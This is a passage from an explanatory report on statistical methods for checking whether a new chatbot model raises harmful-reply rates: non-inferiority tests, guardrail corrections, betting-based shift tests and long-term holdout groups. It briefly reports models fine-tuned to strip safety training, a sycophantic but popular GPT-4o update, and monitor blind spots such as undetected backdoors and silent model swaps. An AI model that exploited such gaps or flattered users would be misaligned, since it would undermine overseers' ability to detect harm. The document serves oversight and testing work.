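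The table's figures are calculated as if turns were independent. If each user contributes 100 turns and risk varies as much between users as in the earlier gamma-Poisson example, the variance doubles. The upper bound in the middle row then rises to 10.5, and the model fails. Adjusting for users' past counts reduces the variance to 1.5 times its value under independence. If the estimated rise stays at 3 after adjustment, the upper bound is 9.5 and the model passes.

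A team that runs the non-inferiority test every day and releases the model the first time it passes will approve too many harmful models. A confidence sequence would allow repeated checks, but the upper bound in the last calculation would be about 15 instead of 9.5. It is usually better to monitor for harm continuously and run the non-inferiority test once, on a planned date. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends setting the stopping criteria for a limited rollout in advance.

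Statistical methods cannot determine Δ, the tolerated rise in the rate of bad replies. In a product that handles a billion turns a week, a Δ of 10 per 100,000 allows 100,000 more bad replies every week. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) warns that quality can decline over a series of approvals, each within its tolerance. For example, five releases that each add 10 bad replies per 100,000 would double the rate from 50 to 100 per 100,000. To prevent this, the developer can compare each candidate with a fixed older model as well as with the current one.

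### Many metrics at once

OpenAI tracks about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If a developer tests 20 independent metrics for harm at the 5% level and rolls back when any of them is significant, it will roll back a harmless model 64% of the time. The standard remedy, Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

Correcting for multiple metrics makes real harm easier to miss. With a million turns in each arm, a single one-sided test misses a rise from 50 to 60 per 100,000 about 9% of the time, or 42% of the time after correction for 20 metrics. A developer could use both thresholds. An uncorrected alarm would prompt people to read the flagged conversations, and a corrected one would trigger an automatic rollback.

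*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses to decide whether to release a change. The rule has four conditions, all of which must hold.

| Metrics | Condition for release | Correction for false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Success: what the change should improve | At least one is significantly better | Divide 5% by the number of success metrics |
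| Guardrail: what it must not harm | All pass a non-inferiority test | None |
| Deterioration: all the above, plus others such as crashes | None is significantly worse | Divide by the number of deterioration and quality tests |
| Quality: whether the experiment itself worked | No test finds a fault | Same as for deterioration |

Success metrics need a correction for multiple testing because one false positive is enough to release a useless change, and each extra metric adds another chance of one. Guardrails don't need this correction because a harmful change has to pass all of them. If harassment has risen by more than its tolerance, the harassment test will wrongly pass the model at most 5% of the time, however many other guardrails there are. For grave harms, 5% may still be too high, and the developer can set a stricter level.

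Schultzberg also argues that if a change truly improves a success metric, releasing it is correct even if a guardrail passed by mistake. This argument suits a music service better than a chatbot. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was popular in OpenAI's live test but still harmful. For safety metrics, the case for leaving guardrails uncorrected therefore has to depend on each harm having its own test.

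The price of many guardrails is that harmless models fail. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them less than 11% of the time. With 20 it would pass about 1% of the time. Their remedy is to give each test more power. When there are *G* guardrails and no success metrics, the allowed chance that a harmless change fails any one guardrail is

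$$\beta^*=\frac{\beta-\alpha_-}{(1-\alpha_-)\,G}$$

where β is the acceptable chance of blocking a harmless change overall, and $\alpha_-$ is the total false alarm rate of the deterioration and quality tests. With β at 20%, $\alpha_-$ at 5% and 20 guardrails, each test needs 99.2% power. For the behaviour in the earlier table, that means about 1.65 million turns per arm, assuming independent turns, compared with 620,000 for a single guardrail at 80% power.

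Spotify's rule would also block the model in the bottom row of that table. Its rise of 3 per 100,000 is well within the tolerance, but is statistically significant with so much data. A developer that has chosen its tolerance carefully might prefer to investigate such a rise rather than block the release.

Schultzberg's reanalysis of 1,296 Spotify experiments and rollouts is rare evidence of how often covariate adjustment affects decisions. With adjustment, 23.1% of comparisons met the conditions for release, a small increase from 21.5% without it. These comparisons used product metrics, most of which presumably track events far more common than harassment.

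### Sequential tests for changes in behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to test whether a language model's behaviour has changed by more than a tolerance ε, with an exact false alarm guarantee. Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, and a scorer rates each answer between 0 and 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, bets on how the two scores will differ. Each round, the test also divides the wealth from these bets by $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the wealth can grow in the long run only if the change is larger than ε.

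The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, then tested for more toxic replies with the tolerance, ε, set to zero. The test often needed only hundreds of prompts. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%. To choose an ε above zero, the researchers changed only Llama 3's sampling settings and measured how much its toxicity scores shifted, which gave a value of 0.0038. In a translation test, they based ε on the shift caused by adding examples to the prompt. The test detected a better translation model in nearly all runs after 100 samples.

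These were large changes, and the toxicity prompts came from a collection made to provoke toxic text. With yes-or-no labels and an ε of 0.0038, the test would allow any rise smaller than 380 per 100,000, which is more than seven times the harassment rate in ChatGPT. Richter and colleagues also say their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which may not appear in general testing. Because the test gives both models the same prompts, it measures the fixed-prompt effect and misses any prompt shift.

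*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found a similar limit in a betting-based test for whether a service had secretly swapped its model. The test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of a different size from the same family, and about 68 for a distinct model. When only the sampling temperature had changed, the test detected the difference less than 1% of the time within 200 queries.

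After full release there may be no second model to compare with. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) monitor a single stream of text or images against a small sample from before any change. Their method continually updates its estimate of what has changed, and on three real datasets it detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed target. Its guarantee is weaker than Richter's because it is asymptotic in the size of the earlier sample and limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one.

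An alarm from a single stream may also mean that the grader has changed. Li proposes having the grader repeatedly mark a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled. Only a change in the grader can move those marks. This correctly identified a silent upgrade of the grading model in all 60 runs. A randomised comparison is less exposed because a new grader starts marking both arms on the same day.

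Li also found that a test on pooled scores never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic could detect it with the same grading budget. A developer may therefore want separate tests for coding, health and personal conversations, but each extra test requires a stricter correction for false alarms. The developer should assign users to these groups by what they discussed before the split.

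### Effects that appear after weeks of use

A person may come to rely on a chatbot over months, or fall into a delusion over a long series of conversations. A two-week rollout cannot measure harms that develop this slowly, however precise its estimates. Schultzberg gives the example of a metric for users' second week, which has no data after four days, even though data on their first day is nearly complete by then. The developer should schedule the test for a slow harm for when its data will exist, and should not count a pass on the faster metrics as a pass on that test.

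Comparing users from different stages of a rollout can reveal some delayed effects without a separate experiment. Suppose a random 5% of users get the new model in March and another random 45% get it in April. In the first week of May, both groups have the same model and are exposed to the same news, but the March group has had the model for a month longer. A higher rate of emotional reliance among all users assigned in March, including any who have since left, than among all those assigned in April would suggest that the harm builds up with use.

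To measure the whole effect, the developer needs to keep some users on the old model after everyone else has moved. One percent may be enough in a large product. If 100 million users each send ten messages a week, a 1% control group produces 10 million turns a week. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 50 of every 100,000 turns and turns are independent. Grading a million turns from each group would then give a standard error of about 3 per 100,000 for the difference between groups.

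Covariate adjustment reduces variance less as a comparison goes on, because the user records from before the split become outdated. If their correlation with current outcomes falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the variance reduction falls from 36% to 9%. The developer cannot replace them with more recent records, because the new model may have influenced those.

To hold people back as a control group, the developer must keep the old model running, and if the new model is safer, those people keep getting less safe replies. The control group therefore needs an end date and its own rule for stopping early. If the developer keeps the same group through several releases, the comparison will show the releases' combined effect and can reveal slow drift that gets through when each release is approved separately. To find which release caused a change, the developer would need a new control group for each one.
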